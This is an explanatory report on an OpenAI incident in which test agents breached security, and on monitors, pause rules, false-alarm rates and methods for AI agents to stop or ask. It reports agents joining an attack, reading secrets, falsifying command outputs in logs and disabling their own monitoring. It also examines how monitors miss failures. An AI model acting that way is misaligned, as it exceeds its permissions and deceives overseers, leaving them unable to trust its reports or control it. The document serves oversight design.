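OpenAI reports that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but it is weak evidence about how well the monitoring would handle the next incident.

After the breach, OpenAI used what it had learned to make its monitors better at catching the kinds of behaviour involved, then tested them on the same incident. Engineers who adjust a monitor to recognise a known attack should expect it to do so, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may look different.

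OpenAI also did not publish a false alarm rate with the result. According to METR, the tests involved tens of thousands of agents. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 harmless runs, staff would have had to examine 200 false alarms along with the real ones. False alarms are particularly hard to limit in a hacking test because much of the permitted work looks suspicious.

An earlier alert would not necessarily have led to a stop. The June alert gave staff two weeks' warning, and they let the test continue. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a severe alert. This rule might have made more difference in June than a better monitor. To get stronger evidence about the monitor, OpenAI could leave the monitor's settings unchanged and have outsiders plant new kinds of misbehaviour among ordinary runs.

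### What outsiders could check

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They estimate that they had records of slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

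The researchers' evidence covers little outside that week. OpenAI set the period for the investigation at 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the May sighting, the events of 19 July, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and had no remit to confirm it. They could therefore describe what the agents did during the attack but could not explain why staff had failed to stop them, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of that failure.

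The records contained far too much text for the three researchers to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. The researchers found that agents had falsified the output of some commands in at least 96 records. All the cases they found were small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

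OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both findings can be true if those logs differ from the records METR received, or if OpenAI counts a log as unaffected when it faithfully copies a false output. The difference matters because a monitor that reads falsified records may miss a failure. However, the agents wrote openly about the tampering in their reasoning, so a monitor that also read the reasoning would still have had evidence of it.

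Jackson and Ford (2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying" in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. The Next Web reported that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. These records would help outsiders reconstruct an attack, but they would not explain a decision by on-call staff to let a test continue.

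By early November a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) urge investigators to examine management's decisions, because an inquiry limited to the models' behaviour could end up supporting the company's defence. Alabama and California have already issued subpoenas. Investigators with subpoena power could obtain the internal messages that would show whom the May team told and why the on-call staff thought the June run could safely continue.

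## Automatic triggers and rules that make stopping the default

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert and let the test continue. If a system runs until someone stops it, it will usually keep running when people are unsure. Engineers have long built devices that instead halt a machine when nobody acts. In August, OpenAI adopted a similar rule for its staff.

### Dead man's switches and watchdogs

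A dead man's switch halts a machine unless a person keeps doing something. On many trains the driver has to hold down a pedal or handle, and letting go applies the brakes. The device detects only pressure on the pedal or handle. In January 2003 a train driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack at the controls. The train kept going and derailed on a bend, killing him and six other people. The guard had an emergency brake but didn't use it. The official inquiry concluded that the weight of the driver's legs had probably held the pedal down.

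Many trains therefore also have a vigilance device, which brakes unless the driver presses a button every so often. Pressing it shows that the driver can still respond, but it can become a habit that takes no attention. An AI agent that paused every 20 minutes unless its user clicked "continue" would stop if she left the building, but it would carry on if she clicked without reading. The chip licences that CNAS proposed work the same way on a slower schedule, since the chip stops unless someone keeps renewing its key.

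A watchdog timer is a counter, usually in separate hardware, that runs down towards zero. A working program resets it at regular intervals. If the program freezes, the counter reaches zero, and the watchdog restarts the computer or puts the machine into a safe state. Some watchdogs also react if a reset comes too early, which can indicate that the program is stuck in a short loop.

A watchdog detects when a program stops resetting its timer, so it misses a program that keeps resetting the timer while doing the wrong thing. The clinic's agent could reset the timer on time while deleting one twin's record after another.

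### Circuit breakers

A stock-market circuit breaker suspends trading when prices fall too far. American exchanges introduced circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under the rules in force since 2013, trading in all US shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. From 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the normal close, only the 20% threshold applies. Circuit breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, each time at the 7% threshold.

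A separate rule for individual shares keeps trades within a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% either way for most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

Stock market circuit breakers trip without anyone having to notice a problem, but they measure only prices. When Knight Capital's router went wrong in 2012, it bought some shares and sold others, and the index moved too little to trip a market-wide breaker. A trigger tied to the $2 million limit on Knight's own account would have been far more useful, because the failure showed up there.

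The threshold also has to suit the system. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of the opening. Many observers blamed the breaker, because traders who saw a halt coming hurried to sell before it. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening.

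### OpenAI's alert-and-pause rule

A price is easy to measure, but no single number shows that an AI agent has gone beyond its task. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors designed to detect this from the agent's behaviour. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

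Looking at the whole sequence of actions should help catch failures that develop one reasonable step at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't covered. OpenAI then added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access.

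The August procedure has two intervals of 30 minutes, which are easy to confuse:

| | Raising the alert | Checking the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Concerning activity in general | The most severe alerts only |
| Starts when | The activity surfaces in the monitoring system | Staff receive the page |
| Must happen within 30 minutes | The system notifies staff | Staff establish that the alert is false, or pause the activity |
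| Status | A target | An instruction to staff |

A severe case could therefore run for an hour after the monitors detect it, plus the time needed to carry out the pause. Neither limit covers the time before detection. If detection takes three days, the company can meet both limits and still stop the agent more than three days after the activity began.

The most severe alerts, which point to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI lets those teams end the experiment at once, without waiting for the deadline. The company is also writing down who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

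The rule reverses the burden of proof. In June, someone who wanted to stop the test would have needed a reason, and the agents kept working when time ran out. Under the August rule, staff pause unless someone can show "conclusively" in time that the alert is false, so they no longer have to be confident that something is wrong.

The security alert of 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, so the rule would have required a pause by 12:33. In OpenAI's timeline, agents read the 956 secrets at about 14:43, more than two hours later. But responders connected the alert with the hacking test only afterwards. At 12:33 they might not have known what to pause, and pausing every possible source would have been a much bigger decision.

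The June alert shows a different weakness, which is that OpenAI's description of the rule doesn't make clear what counts as a false alarm. Responders correctly traced the activity to the test, then judged it harmless. If "false" means that the activity never happened, the rule would have forced a pause. If it means that the activity looks normal for this kind of test, the same people could have made the same decision within half an hour and avoided the pause.

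OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. This would help if someone missed a page on a Sunday morning, but not if a responder replied quickly and made the wrong decision. OpenAI says it eventually aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, though the share varies widely between workloads. The requirement covers reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and evaluations, whenever they involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, it covers all use with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) extends similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools.

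### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and that a monitor catches 89% of these, as Anthropic's classifier did in the test with planted commands. Suppose it also wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions. Out of 100,000 actions, the monitor flags 89 of the 100 dangerous ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 89 of its 1,088 alarms, or about 8%, are real.

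In general, if a share b of all actions is dangerous, H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

Changing one quantity at a time shows which matters most:

| Case | Real alarms per 100,000 actions | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 89 | 999 | 8% |
| Monitor catches every dangerous action | 100 | 999 | 9% |
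| False alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 89 | 100 | 47% |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 89 | 10 | 90% |
| Dangerous actions become half as common | 45 | 1,000 | 4% |

Lowering the false alarm rate makes the alarms much more reliable, while even a perfect hit rate hardly helps. The last row also shows that when a system is safer, each alarm is less likely to be real. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. If Astra really misbehaves half as often and the monitor's error rates stay the same, a larger share of its flags will be false. But OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, so some of the drop could come from missed failures, and it's impossible to tell how much from the flag count alone.

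Checking in stages reduces the false alarms. Suppose a more careful reviewer examines the 1,088 flagged actions, confirming 90% of the real alarms and mistakenly confirming 5% of the false ones. That leaves about 80 real alarms and 50 false ones, so 62% are real. Since the reviewer sees only about 1% of all actions, it can use far more computing power on each. However, the system now catches 80 of every 100 dangerous actions instead of 89. The calculation assumes that the reviewer doesn't make the same mistakes as the first monitor, which may be optimistic if both are similar AI models.

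OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers, from detectors inside the model to an investigation, after which people respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic.

An earlier OpenAI system, which monitored the company's internal coding agents, gives some idea of how many alerts reach people. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system checked tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them set off by deliberate tests. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 sessions, and roughly seven alerts a day. With a false alarm rate of 1% per session, even ten million sessions would have produced about 100,000 false alarms.

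So few alerts are manageable, but they don't show how many failures the system missed. It flagged every case that employees had separately reported, along with others, which is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice. No real session set off the highest level of alert in those five months. If the August rule produces severe alerts as rarely, it will cause few needless pauses, but staff will also have had little practice when a severe alert is real.

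### What false alarms do to the people who answer them

Hospitals have the best-known version of this problem. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded the alarms in five intensive care units for 31 days. The 461 patients' monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, and each bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day. The researchers checked 12,671 of the alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false.

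Staff who hear many alarms may respond more slowly, which is called alarm fatigue. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues used video to time nurses' responses to alarms. Nurses took longer to respond when, in the previous two hours, they had been exposed to more alarms that needed no action. The study was observational, so part of the delay may have come from nurses being busier.

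In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a task to do while alarms sounded that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most people's response rate roughly matched the share of alarms that were real. They ignored the other alarms because they had work to do and had learned how reliable the alarms were, not because they were lazy.

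If OpenAI's responders behaved like this in the starting case above, they would act on about 8% of the alarms. Unless they could tell which alarms were real, they would catch about seven of the 89 dangerous actions the monitor had flagged. The whole system would then have a hit rate of about 7%, compared with 89% for the monitor alone.

The pause rule protects well against this kind of neglect, because the activity no longer continues when staff ignore a severe alert. It protects less well against staff who answer every page but have come to expect false alarms. Someone who has cleared eleven in a row may clear the twelfth on very little evidence. The word "conclusively" is meant to prevent this, but its effect depends on how strictly responders apply it in the middle of the night.

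Properly checking the 1,088 alarms from 100,000 actions would also take one person 544 hours, or more than 13 working weeks, if each alarm took the full 30 minutes. An agent company can perform 100,000 actions very quickly. This is a strong reason to reserve the rule for severe alerts and let software sort the rest, even though the deadline would then not apply to a severe alert that was graded too low.

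### The cost of stopping needlessly

A needless pause wastes computing time and delays whatever people hoped to learn from the run. A broader stop disrupts more work. After the July breach, OpenAI halted all runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and examined each one before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Many of the halted runs were presumably harmless. A significant number were still waiting on 18 August, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the new environments first, so the stop had evidently delayed some of that work too.

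Whether such caution pays depends on what a missed failure costs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, cites experts who put the computing cost of investigating the breach at $4 million to $15 million. A pause that prevented such an incident would therefore save at least $4 million, even without counting the harm to Hugging Face. If responders read "conclusively" as 99% sure that there is no real failure, they will pause whenever the chance of one exceeds 1%. At that chance, a pause at least breaks even if stopping a healthy run costs no more than about $40,000.

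Pausing most small tests would cost well below that, but pausing a large training run might cost more. If the run used 20,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, every idle hour would waste $40,000, and an overnight pause would be hard to justify on a 1% suspicion. With an 8% chance of a real failure, the break-even cost rises to about $350,000. The rule looks sensible for evaluations but less certain for the most expensive runs, unless the harm they could do is also much greater, which it may well be.

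Fully autonomous shutdown would eliminate the half hour that people spend checking. That delay is far too long for a failure like the deletion of PocketOS's database, which took nine seconds. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that faster monitoring could eventually allow checks before an agent acts.

But removing the check turns every false alarm into a stop. In the starting case, the system would halt harmless work 11 times for each real failure it caught. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, it would make about one needless stop for every nine justified ones. Automatic shutdown therefore works best when alarms are rarely wrong or when staff can quickly reverse a stop. Market regulators can accept a crude trigger at 7% partly because trading resumes 15 minutes later.

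### When the monitor is silent

If an alarm sounds only when something is wrong, its silence can also mean that nobody switched it on, as happened in OpenAI's July tests. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents also weakened monitoring during two routine internal tasks that came to light in October. The pause rule can't help in such cases because no page is sent to start the 30 minutes.

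A watchdog can cover part of this gap. Each monitor would regularly signal that it is working, and the activity it covers would pause if the signal stopped, making a missing monitor as noticeable as an alarm. The signal still wouldn't show that the monitor can recognise a failure. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work as intended. A probe for a monitor could plant a known violation and check that someone is paged.

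## How a system can decide to stop or ask when it is unsure

A monitor can judge an AI agent only by its actions, its written reasoning and whatever else the company records. The agent may have information about its own uncertainty that no observer receives. The clinic's agent might estimate a 99% chance that one pair of records belongs to the same patient and a 60% chance for another pair, but both deletions would look the same to the receptionist. If the agent stopped to ask about the second pair, she would not have to notice the problem herself, though she would still have to answer correctly.

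Designers have to decide how much doubt should make an agent ask. They also need a measure of doubt they can trust, and a way to make the agent act on it.

### The ask-or-act threshold

The basic rule comes from C. K. Chow, who studied pattern recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), he derived the best rule for a system that may decline to classify a hard case. It should decline when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of declining. For an agent that can ask a person, this becomes

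ask if p × L > c

where p is the probability that the agent's action is wrong, L is the cost of a mistake and c is the cost of asking. If a wrongly deleted record costs the clinic 100 and a question costs 2 in staff time, the agent should ask whenever p exceeds 2/100, or 2%. At a 5% chance of error, acting costs 5 on average and asking costs 2. At a 1% chance, acting costs only 1, so the question isn't worth the interruption.

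(The threshold for MuleSoft's kill switch had a slightly different form because a justified stop cost nothing there. A question takes up the receptionist's time whether or not the agent was about to make a mistake.)

The threshold should vary from action to action because it depends on how much harm a mistake would do compared with the disruption of asking. An agent that uses one threshold for everything will ask too often about harmless actions and too rarely about dangerous ones. If a holding folder reduced the harm from a wrong deletion from 100 to 4, the agent would need to ask only when it was more likely wrong than right. For an email that could expose patients' data, with a harm of 10,000, it would need to ask if the chance of being wrong was above 0.02%.

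*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that an agent doesn't need to know its exact probability of error, only whether it is above or below the threshold for asking. With a 20% threshold, an agent should go ahead whether it is 88% or 96% sure. A 2% threshold leaves much less room for misjudging that probability. Suppose a mistake carries a loss of 100 and a question a loss of 2. An agent that always reports 99% confidence but is right only 95% of the time will never ask, so its average loss per decision will be 5 instead of 2. Its calibration, the agreement between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, is too poor for this task, though it might be good enough for a less dangerous one.

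Chow's rule also assumes a single decision, whereas an agent makes many. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if each step of a task has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that every step is right falls to about 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100. An agent that looked only at its next step would see a 1% risk each time and never ask, even though the chance of a mistake somewhere would reach roughly 10% after 10 steps. If a person could find and correct that mistake in a review that costs 2, the agent should pause for the review. The agent therefore has to track its uncertainty about the work so far as well as about the next action.

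When the agent asks matters too. It may be equally unsure about two records just before and just after deleting one, but asking beforehand can still prevent the loss. Lin and colleagues favour estimating how much an intervention would help rather than only how likely the task is to fail. Chow's rule remains correct if the benefit of asking always rises with the risk. In a long task, the benefit may not keep rising, because each irreversible action leaves less for a person to save.

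### Trading coverage for fewer errors

In selective prediction, a system decides a case only when its confidence meets a threshold, and leaves the rest to someone else. Coverage is the share of cases it decides itself. If its confidence ranks the cases well, lowering the coverage lowers the error rate among the cases it keeps.

Imagine that the clinic's agent has 1,000 pairs of records to judge. It has a 0.5% chance of error on 600 of them, 3% on another 200, 10% on another 100 and 30% on the last 100. The table assumes that the receptionist always answers correctly, with the same costs of 100 for a mistake and 2 for a question:

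| Pairs the agent asks about | Coverage | Expected errors | Error rate on the pairs it decides | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 49 | 4.9% | 4,900 |
| The 100 most doubtful | 90% | 19 | 2.1% | 2,100 |
| The 200 most doubtful | 80% | 9 | 1.1% | 1,300 |
| The 400 most doubtful | 60% | 3 | 0.5% | 1,100 |
| All | 0% | 0 | None decided | 2,000 |

Asking about 400 pairs gives the lowest total cost, as expected from the 2% threshold, but the first 100 questions prevent 30 errors while the last 200 prevent only six. The benefit also depends on the ranking. If the agent picked its 400 questions at random, it would still make about 29 errors on the remaining pairs, and the total cost would be about 3,740.

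A system can be unsure for different reasons. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity from novelty. A case is ambiguous if the evidence fits more than one answer. For example, two records with similar first names could belong to twins, or to one person whose name was spelled two ways. A case is novel if the system had little or no similar data to learn from, which might be true of records imported from a foreign hospital. A model can be very confident about a novel case because the case resembles a familiar one in some irrelevant way, so designers may need a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

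### When the person may be wrong

The table assumes the receptionist is never wrong, but answering 400 questions would tire anyone. Learning to defer drops this assumption by having the system estimate the person's reliability as well as its own. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, illustrate this with a model that looks for melanoma and is poor at recognising a form without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising that form, patients do better when the model decides despite its low confidence.

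Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that, if every mistake counts equally and asking is free, the system should defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about that case. With a cost for asking, the rule becomes

ask if p × L > e × L + c

where e is the probability that the person answers this question wrongly. In the clinic's case, p has to exceed e by more than two percentage points. If the receptionist gets 1% of such questions wrong in the morning, the agent should ask her when its own chance of error is above 3%. If she gets 10% wrong by the end of a long shift, the threshold rises to 12%.

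If tiredness made her answer one question in ten wrongly, asking her about all 400 doubtful pairs would produce 43 errors in total and cost 5,100, which is worse than never asking. Asking about only the 100 most doubtful pairs would produce 29 errors and cost 3,100.

A person can also be unreliable because they lack information, which the agent can sometimes provide. The receptionist has little to go on if the agent only asks "Delete duplicate record?", but showing her both first names and both medical histories may lower e enough to make the question worthwhile.

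It also matters which question the system asks. An agent told to clear out "old" records should ask what counts as old, because only the user can settle that. An agent that needs a patient's date of birth should look it up instead of asking someone who may not remember it. Lin and colleagues describe a method that picks the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about what the user wants, and asks it only if that reduction is worth the interruption.

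Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer with simulated decision-makers, some of them inconsistent or biased. Even so, the combined system was often more accurate or fairer when the model learned which cases to pass on. Mozannar and Sontag argue that the model and its deferral rule should be trained together. In one of their examples, the expert can handle the larger of two groups perfectly. A simple model trained on everyone does poorly on both groups, but one trained alongside the deferral rule can specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

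This training requires examples of the expert's past decisions, but a person's reliability can change. If all the examples came from morning shifts, the agent would overrate the same receptionist at night.

A system that rates its overseer poorly also has less reason to consult her, a safety problem familiar from the off-switch game. The clinic's agent would ask less often when the staff were most tired. Madras and colleagues assume that either the model or the person must decide every case, but a deletion can usually wait. When both are likely to be wrong, the agent can leave the records alone and ask in the morning. For irreversible actions, designers may want to require a question or a delay regardless of how the agent rates the person.

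### Conformal prediction: asking when more than one option remains

All these rules need a probability of error, and a language model's confidence may be a poor estimate of it. Conformal prediction addresses this by checking the model's confidence against past cases with known answers. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to decide when a robot should ask a person to clarify an instruction, such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

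Their method, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. A language model proposes four possible next actions. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence score.
2. Before deployment, people collect past scenarios and label the correct option in each. The software records how far the model's confidence in the correct option fell short of 1.
3. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate, ε. With N past scenarios, the software sorts the shortfalls from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This is the largest shortfall that it will tolerate.
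4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option whose shortfall is no larger than that.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose a robot is calibrated on nine past scenarios, in which the model's confidence in the correct option was 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10. The shortfall in each scenario is 1 minus that confidence. If the user accepts failure in 20% of tasks, the robot uses the eighth-smallest shortfall, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. That shortfall is 0.70, so the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.30.

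If the model now gives the plastic bowl a score of 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.35, both options remain and the robot asks. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.80 and no other option more than 0.12, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot acts.

The method works because the new scenario is drawn from the same source as the other nine. If all ten shortfalls are ranked by size, the new one is equally likely to take any position, so there is at least an 80% chance that it is among the eight smallest. In that case, the correct option is in the set. This holds even if the model's confidence scores are badly calibrated, but the scores still affect how often the robot asks for help. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last letters on the list, the system still met its target for choosing the right plan, but it asked for help in 86% of scenarios,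 compared with 67% for the main model.

The robot is guaranteed to complete at least 1 − ε of new tasks, counting those in which a person helps. In its basic form, this guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. Ren and colleagues used 400 past scenarios and a stricter cutoff to give a 99% chance that the guarantee would hold for the set they had.

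The guarantee mainly assumes that the past and new scenarios are independent draws from the same distribution. If a clinic calibrated its agent on ordinary families and then took over the patients of a fertility practice, who have more twins, the guarantee would no longer apply. The guarantee also requires the person to choose correctly, or to halt the robot if the right option is missing. The text given to the model has to describe the surroundings accurately, and the robot has to be able to carry out the plan. In a kitchen experiment with a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks.

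The guarantee also does not cover the cases in which the robot acts alone. A robot with an 80% success target might ask for help in 60% of scenarios and never fail in those. It could then act wrongly in half of the remaining 40% and still meet the target. For an emergency stop, the failure rate when the robot acts alone matters more, because nobody has been alerted.

In long tasks, the risk of failure also accumulates. If each step has its own 5% allowance for failure, the allowances for ten steps can add up to 50%. An agent's earlier actions also affect what it encounters later, so the steps are not independent. KnowNo handles this by treating a whole task as one case and using the model's lowest confidence in any correct step. In a food-sorting experiment with a 75% target, the robot chose the right plans in 76% of trials but needed help at some point in 92% of them. Lin and colleagues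 note that standard conformal methods still don't directly cover tasks in which every step depends on the history before it, though some newer methods provide joint guarantees for all stages of a fixed pipeline.

### Where a language model's measure of doubt comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. This can be done with any model, including one the user can reach only over the internet. However, *LLM Microscope* (2025) found that the stated confidence was too poorly calibrated to be of much use. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes untrained models as having a limited ability to judge when to abstain, especially after they have learned to reason step by step.

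Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. If they differ in meaning, the model is probably unsure, but answers that agree may all contain the same mistake. Ren and colleagues tried this with 20 variations of the prompt, which took 20 times as much computing, and found scenarios in which the model never chose the correct option.

Agreement is harder to measure for actions than for answers. Two database queries that look different can return the same records, and two identical requests can have different results if the database has changed in between. Lin and colleagues conclude that designers need to define which actions count as the same for each kind of task.

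Engineers with access to a model's internals can use signals that never appear in its answer. One is the probability the model gives each word as it writes. Another is the probability that the model would reply "True" when shown its own answer. A third is the output of a probe, a small program trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct. *LLM Microscope* reports about 75% accuracy for predictions made from the first piece of the answer alone, so an agent might be able to pause before completing a mistake.

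Probes take little enough computation to run at every step, but most customers of a hosted model can't see the internal activity that probes read. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether probes trained on factual questions also work for actions in long tasks. Signals from inside the model also can't reveal that a tool has returned false information. If another system has stored the wrong date of birth, the clinic's agent may be confident for what seem to be good reasons.

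Some research challenges the idea that a model has private knowledge of its own mistakes. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two large models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict which questions each of them would get right. Given only the questions, each model predicted the other's results about as well as the other did itself. If each had special access to its own doubt, it should have predicted its own results better than the other model did.

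*Masked by Consensus* (2026) suggests that such results could miss any private knowledge a model has about its own mistakes. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so an outside model can predict another's mistakes from the difficulty of the question.

If an outside model can estimate the agent's doubt as well as the agent can, a company could use a separate checker, which would be harder for the agent to influence. But the checker would need to see the same material as the agent. A receptionist looking at a running count of deletions has far less information, so she could still learn something from the agent's doubt even if another model could have worked it out.

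### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

A measure of doubt is useless if the agent ignores it and carries on, and the usual way of grading language models rewards carrying on. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare these models to students taking an exam. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess can only help. Even a 1-in-365 guess at someone's birthday has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with instructions to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

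Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for expressing uncertainty. One was SWE-bench, which tests whether coding agents can repair software. The researchers argue that adding a few tests for honesty won't change much while the main tests still reward guessing, because a model that expresses uncertainty will rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

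Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. A model with probability q of being right then expects to score

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a 50% target, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

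This is Chow's rule written as a score. The clinic's agent should act only when it is at least 98% sure, which corresponds to a penalty of 49 points for a wrong action. Acting correctly avoids the loss of 2 from asking a question, while acting wrongly loses 98 more than asking, or 49 times as much. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme treats every wrong answer as equally bad. An agent's mistakes range from a misnamed file to a lost database, so its confidence target would have to change with the action.

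### Training a model to follow a confidence target

Wu and colleagues tried to train one model to follow different targets by putting a target in each prompt and using the matching penalty, but the model gave wrong answers about as often whatever the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the training method, GRPO. GRPO has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

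Dividing by the standard deviation can erase the difference between a small penalty and a large one. If half the answers in a group are right and half are wrong, a 50% target gives rewards of +1 and −1. A 90% target gives +1 and −9, which become +5 and −5 after subtracting the average of −4. The standard deviations are 1 and 5, so dividing by them turns both pairs into +1 and −1. The difference partly remains only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and few groups contained all three.

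He and colleagues removed the division. Very high targets then produced penalties large enough to destabilise training, so the researchers gradually scaled down the rewards for those targets without changing the best decision. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions a 4-billion-parameter model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to about 81%.

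The model had clearly learned to respond to the target, but it fell about nine points short when the target was 90%. Training used no target above 90%, so the clinic could not get 98% reliability simply by asking for it. The tests also involved only question answering, where a wrong answer does not change the next question, whereas an agent's mistake can affect everything it does afterwards.

*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* proposes training the model's confidence scores instead. The method uses a set of questions to find the threshold that keeps errors within the user's limit, then rewards scores that let the model answer more questions within that limit. It also rewards finer distinctions between scores, because a model that uses only a few round numbers can't rank its cases well.

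### Rewarding a useful question or a safe stop

An agent that only declines leaves the person to work out what went wrong. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) therefore trained a small model to identify the missing information when a question had no answer. They rewarded it for answering answerable questions correctly, and for both abstaining and saying what was missing when a question was unanswerable. For the clinic, "I can't tell whether these are twins because the first names differ" would be much more useful than "I can't complete this task".

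Agents also need to learn when to abandon a task partway through. Lin and colleagues describe a method that rewards an agent for stopping if the task would have failed and penalizes it for stopping if the task would have succeeded, so the agent can't earn the highest reward by always giving up.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes training Claude in ambiguous situations and reinforcing its choice to pause instead of making an assumption. The aim is for Claude to resolve what it can and ask about preferences that only the user can settle. An agent may misread what the user wants if it never asks, but it loses most of its usefulness if it asks about everything. Anthropic presents this training as a supplement to permission systems and human oversight.

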